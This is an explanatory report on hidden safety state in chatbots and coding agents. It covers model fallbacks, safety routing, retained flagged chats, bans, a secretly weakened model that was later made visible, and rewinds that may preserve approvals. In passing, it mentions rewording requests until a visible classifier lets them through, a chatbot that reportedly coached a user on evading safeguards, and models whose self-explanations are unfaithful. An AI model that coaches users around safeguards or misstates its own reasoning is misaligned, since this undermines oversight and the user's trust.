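In the Claude apps, users see a notice when the model switches and a label on the response showing which model answered. Anthropic now intends all these fallbacks to be visible, though it initially hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards (Fortune, 2026). If the notice belongs to the reply that an edit replaces, it will probably disappear with that reply, and the picker will stay on Opus with no explanation nearby.

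### ChatGPT's safety routing

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a more temporary kind of switch for ChatGPT in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. Some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer on a problem before they answer, and OpenAI had found that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

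Users noticed the switches later that month, and many were angry. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that routing happened "on a per-message basis", that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users got no notice of a switch and that some had identified the model they were switched to as "gpt-5-chat-safety". According to one user's technical review, even harmless emotional messages were often sent to that model. Users could not turn the routing off at the time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

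If ChatGPT chose the model separately for each message, it needed no record of earlier switches, and editing out the sensitive text should have returned the user to the model they had selected. This is an inference, because neither Turley's statement nor OpenAI's announcement mentions editing.

A model switch can look permanent even when the system makes a new decision for each message. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying user complained that chats would eventually switch to a restricted version of GPT-5 and stay there, whatever the user selected or talked about. The user suspected a bug, but the router may have processed the whole conversation each time and kept detecting the same sensitive passage. OpenAI's announcement describes an existing router that chooses a model based on the conversation context. One complaint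 can't show which explanation is right, and the user doesn't mention trying an edit or a new chat.

Turley's September 2025 description may no longer apply, and OpenAI's later posts don't settle whether it does. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) mentions that ChatGPT had rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, but not how long a switch lasts. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how ChatGPT uses earlier warning signs, including those from other conversations, when it replies. It doesn't cover model routing or edits.

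### Rerouting in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can switch models over cybersecurity concerns. When OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted users more freedom, it warned that automated monitors might affect legitimate security work. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an April blog post (Vaughan, 2026), reports that the monitors evaluated the conversation in real time and sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. Users could see the switch in a notice inside Codex and in the model field of the API logs.

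Repeated flags could lead to a second stage, in which Codex rerouted all of the account's requests until the user resolved the flags through Trusted Access or the restriction expired.

An edit should help in the first stage if the monitors read only the current transcript. In the second stage, the record is tied to the account, so neither an edit nor a new chat should help. Users could tell the stages apart by opening a new chat in an empty folder and asking for something harmless. If GPT-5.2 also answers that request, the restriction is probably on the account.

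This could affect people doing ordinary work. Vaughan (2026) lists complaints filed on Codex's GitHub page up to July, including one about repeated interruptions to routine maintenance of a local code repository (issue #28015) and one about an account being flagged during normal software development (#12171). If such false positives count towards the second stage, a user could edit out every flagged message and still reach that stage.

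OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex. For the API, it describes errors and loss of access, but no switch to a weaker model. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain can also get an error on a single suspicious request. OpenAI explains how to appeal a restriction before its seven days are up, but doesn't say whether editing or deleting the flagged message makes any difference.

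## Which safety records outlast an edited or deleted conversation?

Records attached to an account can outlast an edit to a conversation, and often its deletion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep some flagged or reviewed chats after the user deletes them, and ChatGPT can carry notes about dangerous situations from one conversation to another. But a surviving record isn't always safety state, because an archived copy changes what a user can do only if a safety system or a reviewer consults it.

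### ChatGPT's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which are short notes about things a user said in earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

The notes are for requests that look harmless on their own but not alongside an earlier chat. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can use the notes to calm the situation, leave out dangerous details or suggest something safer. It doesn't need a note within a single conversation, because the earlier messages are in the transcript. OpenAI has also trained the model to take more account of warning signs within a conversation. Editing out such a sign should remove its influence, unless ChatGPT has already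 put it in a summary.

OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" but doesn't say how long. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions no page where users can read, correct or delete them, and doesn't say whether a summary is deleted along with the chat it came from.

Changing the privacy settings doesn't turn the feature off. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that limited safety uses of context continue when memory is off. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the same of temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, including unpersonalised ones. In the three-arm test described earlier, turning memory off therefore wouldn't guarantee a clean new chat if the test concerned self-harm or violence, though a request for a picture of a coffee cup should be unaffected.

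Suppose Leila is writing a thriller and asks ChatGPT, in the voice of her villain, about poisoning a colleague. She deletes the chat. A week later, in a new chat, she asks how long her own medicine stays in the blood. If a summary of the deleted chat survived but left out the novel, ChatGPT might give an oddly guarded answer, and nothing on her screen would explain why. But someone in real danger might also delete a chat, perhaps out of embarrassment, and the summary could then prevent a death.

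OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to be difficult and reported how much ChatGPT's rate of safe responses improved.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret without the rates before and after. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 40% to 90%. OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could come from many small errors or from a few badly wrong summaries, and the second would be worse for someone like Leila.

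In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't show what happens when a summary is inaccurate and the user asks an innocent question on a sensitive subject.

### Memories of deleted chats

Saved memories, the details a chatbot stores to personalise its answers, can also remain after a chat is deleted. ChatGPT stores them separately from the chat history, so to remove a detail, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat where it first came up. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

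In Claude's older memory system, which Anthropic now offers only to Enterprise customers, deleting a conversation also removes it from Claude's summary of the user within 24 hours. The newer system keeps memories from a deleted conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The same page says that memory "reflects changes to your conversations as they happen", but doesn't say whether editing a message corrects a memory that Claude has already saved from it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that deleting a past chat stops Gemini from using it for personalisation.

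Claude's memories are meant for convenience, but like attached files, they can trigger a block on a Fable model. A security researcher could delete a chat about malware, start a new one, and have a classifier flag the memory of the old chat. The researcher could find the cause, because Claude's settings list all its memories by topic and let users edit or delete each one. OpenAI has not described a similar list for ChatGPT's safety summaries.

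### How long companies keep deleted and flagged chats

The table gives the periods that the three companies publish for their consumer products.

| Company | Chat the user deletes | Flagged, banned or reviewed chat | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | No fixed limit if OpenAI bans the content or the account | No period given |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 2 years after an automated flag | Up to 7 years |
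| Google | No fixed deadline in its Gemini notice | Up to 3 years if a human has reviewed it | No period given |

In each case the chat disappears from the user's view long before the company has to erase its copy. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows longer retention for security, legal duties and dealing with abuse. According to the policy, OpenAI also keeps a record of each request to erase personal data, to prove that it complied.

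Anthropic is the only one of the three to give a retention period for classifier scores, the ratings its automated systems assign to a chat. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, an automated flag is enough to start the longer retention periods, so a false positive can start them too. The score can then outlast the text by about five years, during which nobody can reread the conversation to check whether the score was right. Anthropic doesn't say whether it uses old scores in decisions about accounts or deletes them after a successful appeal.

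Google's three-year copies are less likely to affect the user because Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. Google says this is why deleting the account's activity doesn't delete the copies. But it also keeps some data longer to prevent fraud and abuse, without giving a limit, and those records could remain attached to an account.

Private modes shorten these retention periods, but providers still keep a copy for safety. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats with the account for 72 hours. OpenAI may keep temporary ChatGPT chats for up to 30 days, and longer for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic deletes incognito chats on its business plans within 30 days unless it flags them as violations.

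Deleting a flagged chat can hurt a user who later appeals a ban. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, neither the user nor the company's support staff can restore a deleted chat. The user may therefore have no copy to quote from in the appeal, while OpenAI may still have one.

### Warnings, bans and appeals

A warning or a ban is stored state that plainly affects the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's review process. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff review the exchange and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user. A ban may extend to the person's other accounts, and OpenAI may try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

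Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules, and it may ban an account for repeated violations. For API customers, the warnings depend on the amount of violating activity across the whole account. Users can dispute a warning by email or appeal a ban through a form. Anthropic can also put an entire organisation on hold, and members whose own accounts are in good standing can then request a review. Banned users can still delete their accounts and export data, though the violation may limit the export.

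Neither company says that editing or deleting a message removes it from consideration. Since both may keep the text of a violation after the user deletes it, it's safer to assume the violation still counts. Users may see no sign of this for a long time, so the lack of a warning in DeVilling's experiment doesn't show that OpenAI kept no record.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, according to its transparency reporting. The overturned bans equal about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans, although some appeals may concern bans from before July. These rates don't measure how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. Many of the accounts may belong to spammers who never expected to win an appeal, and some wrongly banned people probably opened an account with a competitor instead.

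### When Claude ends a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps, a restriction designed to be easy to undo. Claude was to end a chat only if the user asked it to, or as a last resort in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, after attempts to redirect the user had failed. Anthropic told Claude not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

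Once Claude ends a conversation, the user can't continue from that point. They can start a new chat immediately, and their other conversations aren't affected. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed conversation and continue on a new branch. Anthropic allowed this editing so that people wouldn't lose long conversations that mattered to them.

The choice fits the feature's purpose. Anthropic introduced it as part of its research on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration, and not mainly to keep dangerous information from users. A user who returns to an earlier message leaves the abusive exchange behind, and Claude can end the new branch if the abuse starts again. Resetting a ban for planning violence would be much riskier, because the danger comes from the person rather than from one exchange.

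### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, reports that OpenAI confirmed the chats had raised concerns about possible violent intentions. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

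The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI already had a system for detecting returning banned users, but it found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) describes the second account as a way around the ban. O'Leary doesn't say what the shooter used it for.

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals before the letter, to account for dangerous users who never mention a target, a method or a date. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have told the police about the account it banned in June. OpenAI also promised in the letter to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning violators, regularly check the thresholds of its automated systems, and refer users in distress to local sources of help.

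The case is weak evidence for keeping deleted chats longer, because OpenAI had found the first account and its staff had reviewed the violation. The failures were in the decision about the police and in not connecting the second account to the first. A ban can survive every edit and deletion within an account and still have no effect on another account that the company hasn't linked to it. Keeping records did have one benefit in this case, since OpenAI still had information about the banned account to offer the police many months later.

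Investigators are still seeking records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI also lost a bid to keep the shooter's chat logs from the public (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). Global News cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards.

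### Should deletion clear the record?

Companies have a good reason to keep some records, because some harms are visible only as a pattern across conversations. Ten chats may each contain a question that a nurse or a novelist could ask, but together amount to a plan. If deleting a chat also erased its warning signs, a careful user could hide the pattern. A privacy advocate could reply that a company can count incidents without keeping people's words. Anthropic partly does this by keeping scores longer than the text. Keeping less text protects privacy, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a score is hard to challenge without the text behind it.

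Investigators have their own reason to want deleted chats kept, since someone who has used a chatbot to plan a crime has an obvious motive to delete the evidence. But that reason alone would justify keeping everyone's deleted chats, because nobody knows in advance which ones the police will need. Keeping only flagged chats is a reasonable limit, even though it loses whatever the classifiers missed.

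The law sometimes requires a company to keep deleted conversations. In 2025, a court order in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI told users that the order didn't change whether it trained its models on their chats. A legal duty to preserve a conversation also doesn't justify letting a safety system use it. The company can store a copy for the court and still treat the chat as deleted everywhere else.

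The privacy objection is most serious for the records most useful for safety. A note that someone talked about suicide is far more sensitive than a note that they prefer short answers, and a leak or a court order could expose it. OpenAI addresses this by keeping the summaries narrow and temporary and by restricting reviewers' access to user data. These limits lower the risk, but users can't judge by how much without knowing how long the summaries are kept.

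European law gives users more grounds to challenge these records. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) recognises a right to have personal data deleted, and a right to object when OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using the data. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company keep data it needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim, and reject an objection if it can show compelling grounds that override the user's interests. Preventing violence could be such a ground, but the company has to show that it applies, which would be harder for an old false positive.

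Companies can respond to worries about error by pointing to their appeals processes. Appeals work reasonably well against bans, because users know they have been banned. An appeals process does not help someone like Leila, who gets a guarded answer and has no reason to suspect that a mistaken note caused it.

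## What do users conclude when undo does not restore the earlier behaviour?

Users can't appeal a restriction they don't know about, but they may notice its effects and look for a cause. Someone who edits a message and gets the same refusal, or a noticeably weaker answer, will probably blame something visible or familiar, such as the new wording, the account or the model. They are less likely to suspect a flag on the conversation, because the edit seemed to remove the reason for one.

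Little research has measured how often people make each of these guesses after a failed edit. The closest evidence comes from research on undo, software with hidden modes, and social media moderation, and from a June 2026 dispute over a safeguard that Anthropic hid from the people it affected.

### Why people trust undo

In 1992, Gregory Abowd and Alan Dix argued that undo is better understood as the user's intention to recover from a mistake than as a function of the system. In *Alas I am Undone* (1996), Dix, Mancini and Levialdi added that the real purpose of undo is to reduce risk. People use computers to get large effects from small actions, so a small slip can also do a lot of damage.

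People who trust undo may take more chances. If it works 99% of the time, some of them will make errors they can't reverse and would have avoided without undo. Dix and colleagues give an example from Microsoft Word 5.1. A user who accidentally deleted text could still undo the deletion after switching to page layout view. If the user switched to outline view instead, Word greyed out the undo command.

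Dix and colleagues argue from examples and didn't measure whether people took more risks. They cite experiments in which users of Word 5.1 couldn't always predict what undo would do but still found it useful.

Microsoft Word greyed out the undo command when it wasn't available, so the user knew they couldn't undo. When a user edits a message to a chatbot, the new message replaces the old one and a new reply arrives, so the undo appears to have worked. A user might therefore ask a borderline question, assuming they can take it back, and add a violation to their account record that editing the message won't remove.

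Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics, a standard checklist for designers since 1994, include keeping users informed about the state of the system and supporting undo. A product with hidden safety state offers undo but does not show users what undo does.

### Modes the user can't see

A mode is a system state that changes what the same action does. People make a mode error when they misjudge the state and do something that would have been right in a different one, such as turning the ignition key when the engine is already running. A conversation is in a mode when it has moved to a fallback model or when a flag blocks every picture.

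*The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) tested ways of making a mode noticeable. Half of the 24 participants were experienced users of vi, a text editor with a reputation for mode errors. In vi, the same keys either move the cursor or type letters, depending on the mode. The participants had to insert a dummy word after every capitalised word in a document, while a second computer interrupted them every few seconds. They either switched modes with keys or held down a foot pedal while typing. In half the conditions, the whole screen turned dark pink in typing mode.

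The pedal and the pink screen both reduced errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. On the broader of two error counts, the pedal accounted for about 16% of the variation and the screen for about 5%. The pedal also helped people resume work faster after an interruption, while the screen colour made no significant difference to how quickly they resumed. In a second experiment, a pedal that people had to keep pressed worked better than one that locked in place. Sellen and colleagues concluded that people make fewer mode errors when they maintain the mode themselves.

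In AI products, the safety system usually maintains the mode. The fallback notice and the model picker in the Claude apps are much easier to overlook than a pink screen. Someone in a flagged conversation may not know there is a mode to check, whereas the participants in the vi experiment knew there were two modes and had practised switching between them.

In 1983, two years after defining mode errors, Don Norman advised designers to make the state of the system clearly available to the user, ideally in an unambiguous form, according to O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) similarly attributes accidents in automated industries to inadequate feedback rather than to automation itself. By that standard, a product may switch models for safety reasons as long as users can tell that it has.

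### Three wrong diagnoses

Suppose the real cause is a flag on the conversation. The table shows where each wrong guess leads.

| What the user concludes | What they may do next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The new wording is forbidden | Reword it again, or drop the subject | More refusals, which seem to confirm the guess |
| The account is flagged | Write to support, or stop using the product | They never try a new chat, which would have worked |
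| The model has got worse | Complain, or switch to a competitor | They judge the model by one restricted conversation |

The first mistake is the hardest to correct from inside the chat. Someone who had seen only one of the affected chats in DeVilling's experiment could reasonably think that ChatGPT no longer made pictures of coffee cups. Every further attempt would support that belief, because the user would be rewording the request in the same conversation.

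Users who suspect their account is the cause are sometimes right, since companies do keep account records that outlast an edit. Users who think the model has got worse can also be partly right if the conversation has moved to a fallback model, but they are wrong to think the change affects every conversation. Companies have also given users reason to suspect that a model has got worse. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that developers had complained earlier in the year that quiet changes to Claude Code had degraded its performance.

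### ChatGPT's explanations of its own refusals

Many users will ask the chatbot what went wrong. In the 13 chats where ChatGPT blamed earlier requests, it was broadly right, because something in the opening had caused the refusals. In one, it said that nothing was wrong with asking for a modern kitchen and that the previous chain of requests had caused the block.

Its advice was less reliable. Four times it suggested starting a new conversation, the only remedy DeVilling found. In another chat, it suggested sending a new prompt for a "completely original abstract pattern". A user who followed that advice would have stayed in the same conversation, where the new prompt would probably have failed too, giving the user more reason to blame the wording.

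A model's explanation of a filter is weak evidence because the model usually can't observe the filter. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as separate AI systems that prevent the main model from responding. If ChatGPT's image filter is also separate, the language model may get an error message but not the reason for it. It can still notice that a harmless request failed after two refusals and guess that the failure is connected to them, but so could anyone reading the chat. So the 13 explanations add little to the evidence from the refusals themselves.

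Models can also be wrong about their own reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but they gave other reasons for their answers and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, describes Mythos 5 as unusually sceptical of its self-reports. In interviews about its welfare, it repeatedly asked researchers to check what it said against evidence of its internal states.

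The model's answer is more reliable if the product gives it the facts. A product could add a line to the model's instructions stating that image generation is off for the rest of the conversation, and the model could then include this in its answer. OpenAI's 2025 promise that ChatGPT would name its active model when asked presumably relied on something similar.

### Hidden moderation on social media

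Social media users have faced the same problem for longer with shadowbanning, where a platform hides or demotes a person's posts without telling them. The person sees fewer replies and has to work out whether the cause is the platform, the post or the audience.

People can misread filtering even when it isn't a punishment. Eslami, Rickman, Vaccaro and colleagues (2015) showed 40 Facebook users which of their friends' posts had been missing from their News Feeds. Of the 40, 25 hadn't known that Facebook filtered the feed. Some had wrongly assumed that a friend had chosen to exclude them, when Facebook's software had filtered out the posts.

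In a 2022 survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, Gabriel Nicholas found that nearly one in ten American social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them. A survey can't show how many were right, and the users usually can't find out either. Kelley Cotter (2021), who studied shadowbanning among Instagram influencers, coined the term "black box gaslighting" for cases where a platform uses its superior knowledge of its own algorithms to make users doubt a well-founded suspicion.

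Users are often confused even when a restriction really did occur. *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling, Gilbert and Bruckman, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of a moderator or automated tool removing one of their posts. About 37% didn't understand why, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair, but the explanation may not be the cause, since moderators may explain the clearer cases more often.

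Research on chatbots has concentrated on refusals that users can see. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng et al., 2025), 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. The style of the response mattered far more to them than the motive behind the request. Giving general information without the dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. That finding complicates the case for openness, because users may prefer a partial answer that isn't labelled as partial to an honest refusal.

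### What Anthropic hid in Fable 5

Anthropic went further than a partial answer when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). It said that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and that users would always be told. It didn't mention a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed only in the 319-page system card.

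The fourth safeguard covered frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic originally wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable would still answer, but less effectively, rather than fall back to another model. Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but Willison (2026) quoted it at length.

Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt before the model read it, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its behaviour in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of the model's parameters). It introduced them with the phrase "methods such as", so we can't tell which methods were in use at launch. In the revised system card, Anthropic confirmed that the first version involved "runtime modification of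 Claude's capabilities" and added that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures.

Anthropic published the policy but hid each use of it. Some news reports got this wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly sent requests to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't disclose the restriction. WinBuzzer described the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, but distillation was one of the categories with a visible fallback.

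Users affected by the safeguard could not have discovered it by editing their prompts. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed out that a developer with a bad answer couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. Ready runs a small travel app and had trained some of its AI components himself, as is common in ordinary software companies. If he reworded a question and got a better answer, he couldn't tell whether the new wording was clearer or had avoided the safeguard. Anthropic's description also didn't cover whether the restriction ended with the request that triggered it.

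Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If 5% of answers are bad for ordinary reasons and every weakened answer is bad, about 0.6% of an average user's bad answers would be deliberate. But if the affected organisations were of average size and accounted for all the affected traffic, the safeguard would weaken the answers to at least 30% of their requests, and about 90% of their bad answers would be deliberate. AI developers probably send more requests than average, which would lower both percentages. A company like Ready's had no way of knowing whether it was among the affected organisations.

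### The reversal and the argument over secrecy

The criticism started within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though he found them annoying. He objected to Anthropic making the model less intelligent without telling him, and asked why it didn't use a classifier and a fallback for AI research too. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research.

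By 10 June, Anthropic had told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and API users would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction in place. Lambert later wrote that the change addressed a key concern but didn't fully restore trust.

In the statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic also said it kept the safeguard secret so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, made the same case more fully in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*. He argued that a notice tells people exactly which requests trip the classifier,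 so they can reword a request until it gets through. To compensate, the company has to block a much wider range of requests, including harmless ones.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thought secrecy was worse, because it makes people suspicious of far more requests than the safeguard affects. He would prefer a visible switch in 0.3% of cases to a hidden one in 0.03% if the hidden one made people worry about 3% of their queries. The 0.3% and 3% are illustrative. But he did see many people on Twitter confidently claiming that the true rate must be well above Anthropic's figure, and they have no way to discover that they are wrong when the safeguard is hidden.

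He also argued that every AI company uses training to suppress some answers invisibly. That is true, but a limit from training applies to all users of a model, so they can compare results and learn where it is. Fable's hidden safeguard could make the same model behave differently from one request to the next. This matters particularly to researchers who test models, because they could mistake a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability.

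The reply seems stronger than the case for secrecy, at least for a product that people rely on for technical work. Anthropic itself warned that the visible version might produce more false positives, which is a drawback of openness, but a user who sees a false positive can report it or use another model.

### Reasons for restrictions under EU law

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services, which store user-provided information at users' request, to explain certain restrictions. A hosting service must give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" if it restricts them because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. This covers removing or demoting content, suspending payments, suspending or ending all or part of the service, and closing an account. The Act's preamble mentions shadowbanning as a way of restricting visibility.

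If the service has the user's contact details, it must give them the statement no later than the start of the restriction, except for deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule or law the service relied on, any use of automated tools, the ways to contest the decision and, where relevant, how long the restriction lasts.

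Whether Article 17 applies to chatbots depends on the part of the product. A chat that a user publishes through a shared link looks like hosted content. A private chat history may also qualify, because the company stores the user's messages for them. The model's reply is a harder case, because the company's system generates it and the user didn't provide it.

If a chatbot counts as a hosting service, a ban for breaking the terms is the clearest case for a statement of reasons. A single refusal probably doesn't require one, because the company hasn't removed or hidden anything the user provided. A block on all pictures for the rest of a conversation falls in between. A user could call it a partial suspension of the service, imposed because of an earlier message. The company could reply that the service is still available in a new chat.

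The same argument could apply to Fable's original safeguard, which Anthropic justified partly by its ban on using Claude to develop competing models. If weakening the answers counted as a partial suspension, a general notice in a system card would not have been enough, because Article 17 requires a statement to each affected user. The duration would be the most useful part of that statement for someone stuck in a chat like DeVilling's, who would learn from it that the block ends with the conversation.

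## What can go wrong when a tool-using agent is rewound?

Rewinding a tool-using agent can leave its files, conversation and permissions at different points in time, and it doesn't undo anything the agent did outside the product. The agent may then trust a security check of files that have since changed back, use a single approval twice, or ignore a limit the user set. In 2026, researchers demonstrated several of these failures in working agents, including two coding agents. The main evidence about the permissions and limits that users set in coding agents comes from the companies' own documents, which leave out much of the safety state.

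### What the products restore

The table compares four products. Cline is a coding agent that works inside a code editor. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a framework, or software library, for building agents.

| Product | What a rewind can restore | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The conversation, Claude's file edits, or both | Changes by shell commands, most subagents' edits, most of the user's own edits |
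| Copilot CLI | The conversation, alone or with the files Copilot changed | Files the user has edited since, files over 10 MB |
| Cline | The conversation, the project's files, or both | Running programs, installed software, files outside the project |
| Google ADK | The session's messages, data and saved files | Data shared between sessions, external systems |

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before every prompt, but Anthropic says these checkpoints track only the changes Claude makes with its file-editing tools. A rewind therefore restores a line that Claude deleted with one of those tools, but not a line it deleted with a shell command. Users who let Claude work unattended may not know which method it used.

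GitHub's instructions for Copilot CLI contradict each other about whether a rewind discards the user's own edits. According to GitHub's June 2026 version of the page, a rewind returned the whole workspace to its earlier state, including the Git commit and branch, and deleted any newer files, so the warning about losing manual edits was correct. By September, a rewind restored only the files Copilot had changed, but the old warning was still on the page. The June rewind would have removed a script that Copilot had downloaded with a shell command. The newer one might leave it there, because GitHub doesn't specify whether files from shell commands count as Copilot's changes.

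Cline takes a snapshot of the project after each tool use and tells users that they can let it move fast instead of carefully reviewing every change, because the "cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". That may be true of a bad edit, but not of a command that deletes a cloud database. In 1996, Dix and colleagues warned about this kind of confidence in undo.

In Google's ADK, developers decide what a rewind covers when they name each item of data, perhaps without realising it. The name sets the item's level, and a rewind restores session-level data but leaves user-level and app-level data unchanged. According to Google, a name that starts with "user:" makes the item available in all of that user's sessions. An approval for refunds stored as "user:refunds_approved" therefore survives a rewind. Without the prefix, the approval would return to its earlier value. ADK also doesn't restore everything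 in a single step, so Google advises developers not to rewind a session while it is active.

### Permissions after a rewind

"Allow for this session" permissions in Claude Code probably survive a rewind, because a rewind happens inside the running program. Neither Anthropic's description of the rewind menu nor GitHub's account of a rewind mentions permissions, but Anthropic's *Manage sessions* explains what happens to them when a conversation is branched. A user who branches from inside Claude Code keeps all of these permissions because the same program is still running. If the user instead forks the session from the command line, a new process starts and asks for them again.

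Permissions that Claude Code saves to a settings file probably survive a rewind too, because the program writes that file itself and checkpoints cover only edits made by Claude's editing tools.

Claude Code also has permission modes, which determine how much Claude can do without asking. In plan mode, Claude can explore a project but normally can't edit it. When the user approves a plan, the session leaves plan mode and Claude starts editing. A user who then rewinds to a point before the approval might expect plan mode to return, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does. If plan mode doesn't return, Claude could start editing in response to a request the user meant as a planning question.

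Anthropic is more careful in two similar situations. If a Claude Code session ended in the mode that skips nearly all permission checks, a user who resumes it from the terminal has to turn that mode on again. Anthropic also says that since 6 November 2026, a cloud session that moves to another machine drops its temporary permissions if it can't keep all of its restrictions. In both cases Claude Code may ask for an approval it already had, which is safer than acting on one that may no longer apply.

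Lasting permissions are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and that 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips checks. Asking for permission again after every rewind might not help much, because users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests. They rejected 39% of plans, so asking them to confirm the whole plan again might get more attention.

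### Blocked actions and limits stated in chat

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews most risky actions in place of the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about each action again. The total lasts for the whole session and resets only when it reaches 20, so a rewind shouldn't lower it. Anthropic doesn't specify what a rewind does to the count of blocks in a row.

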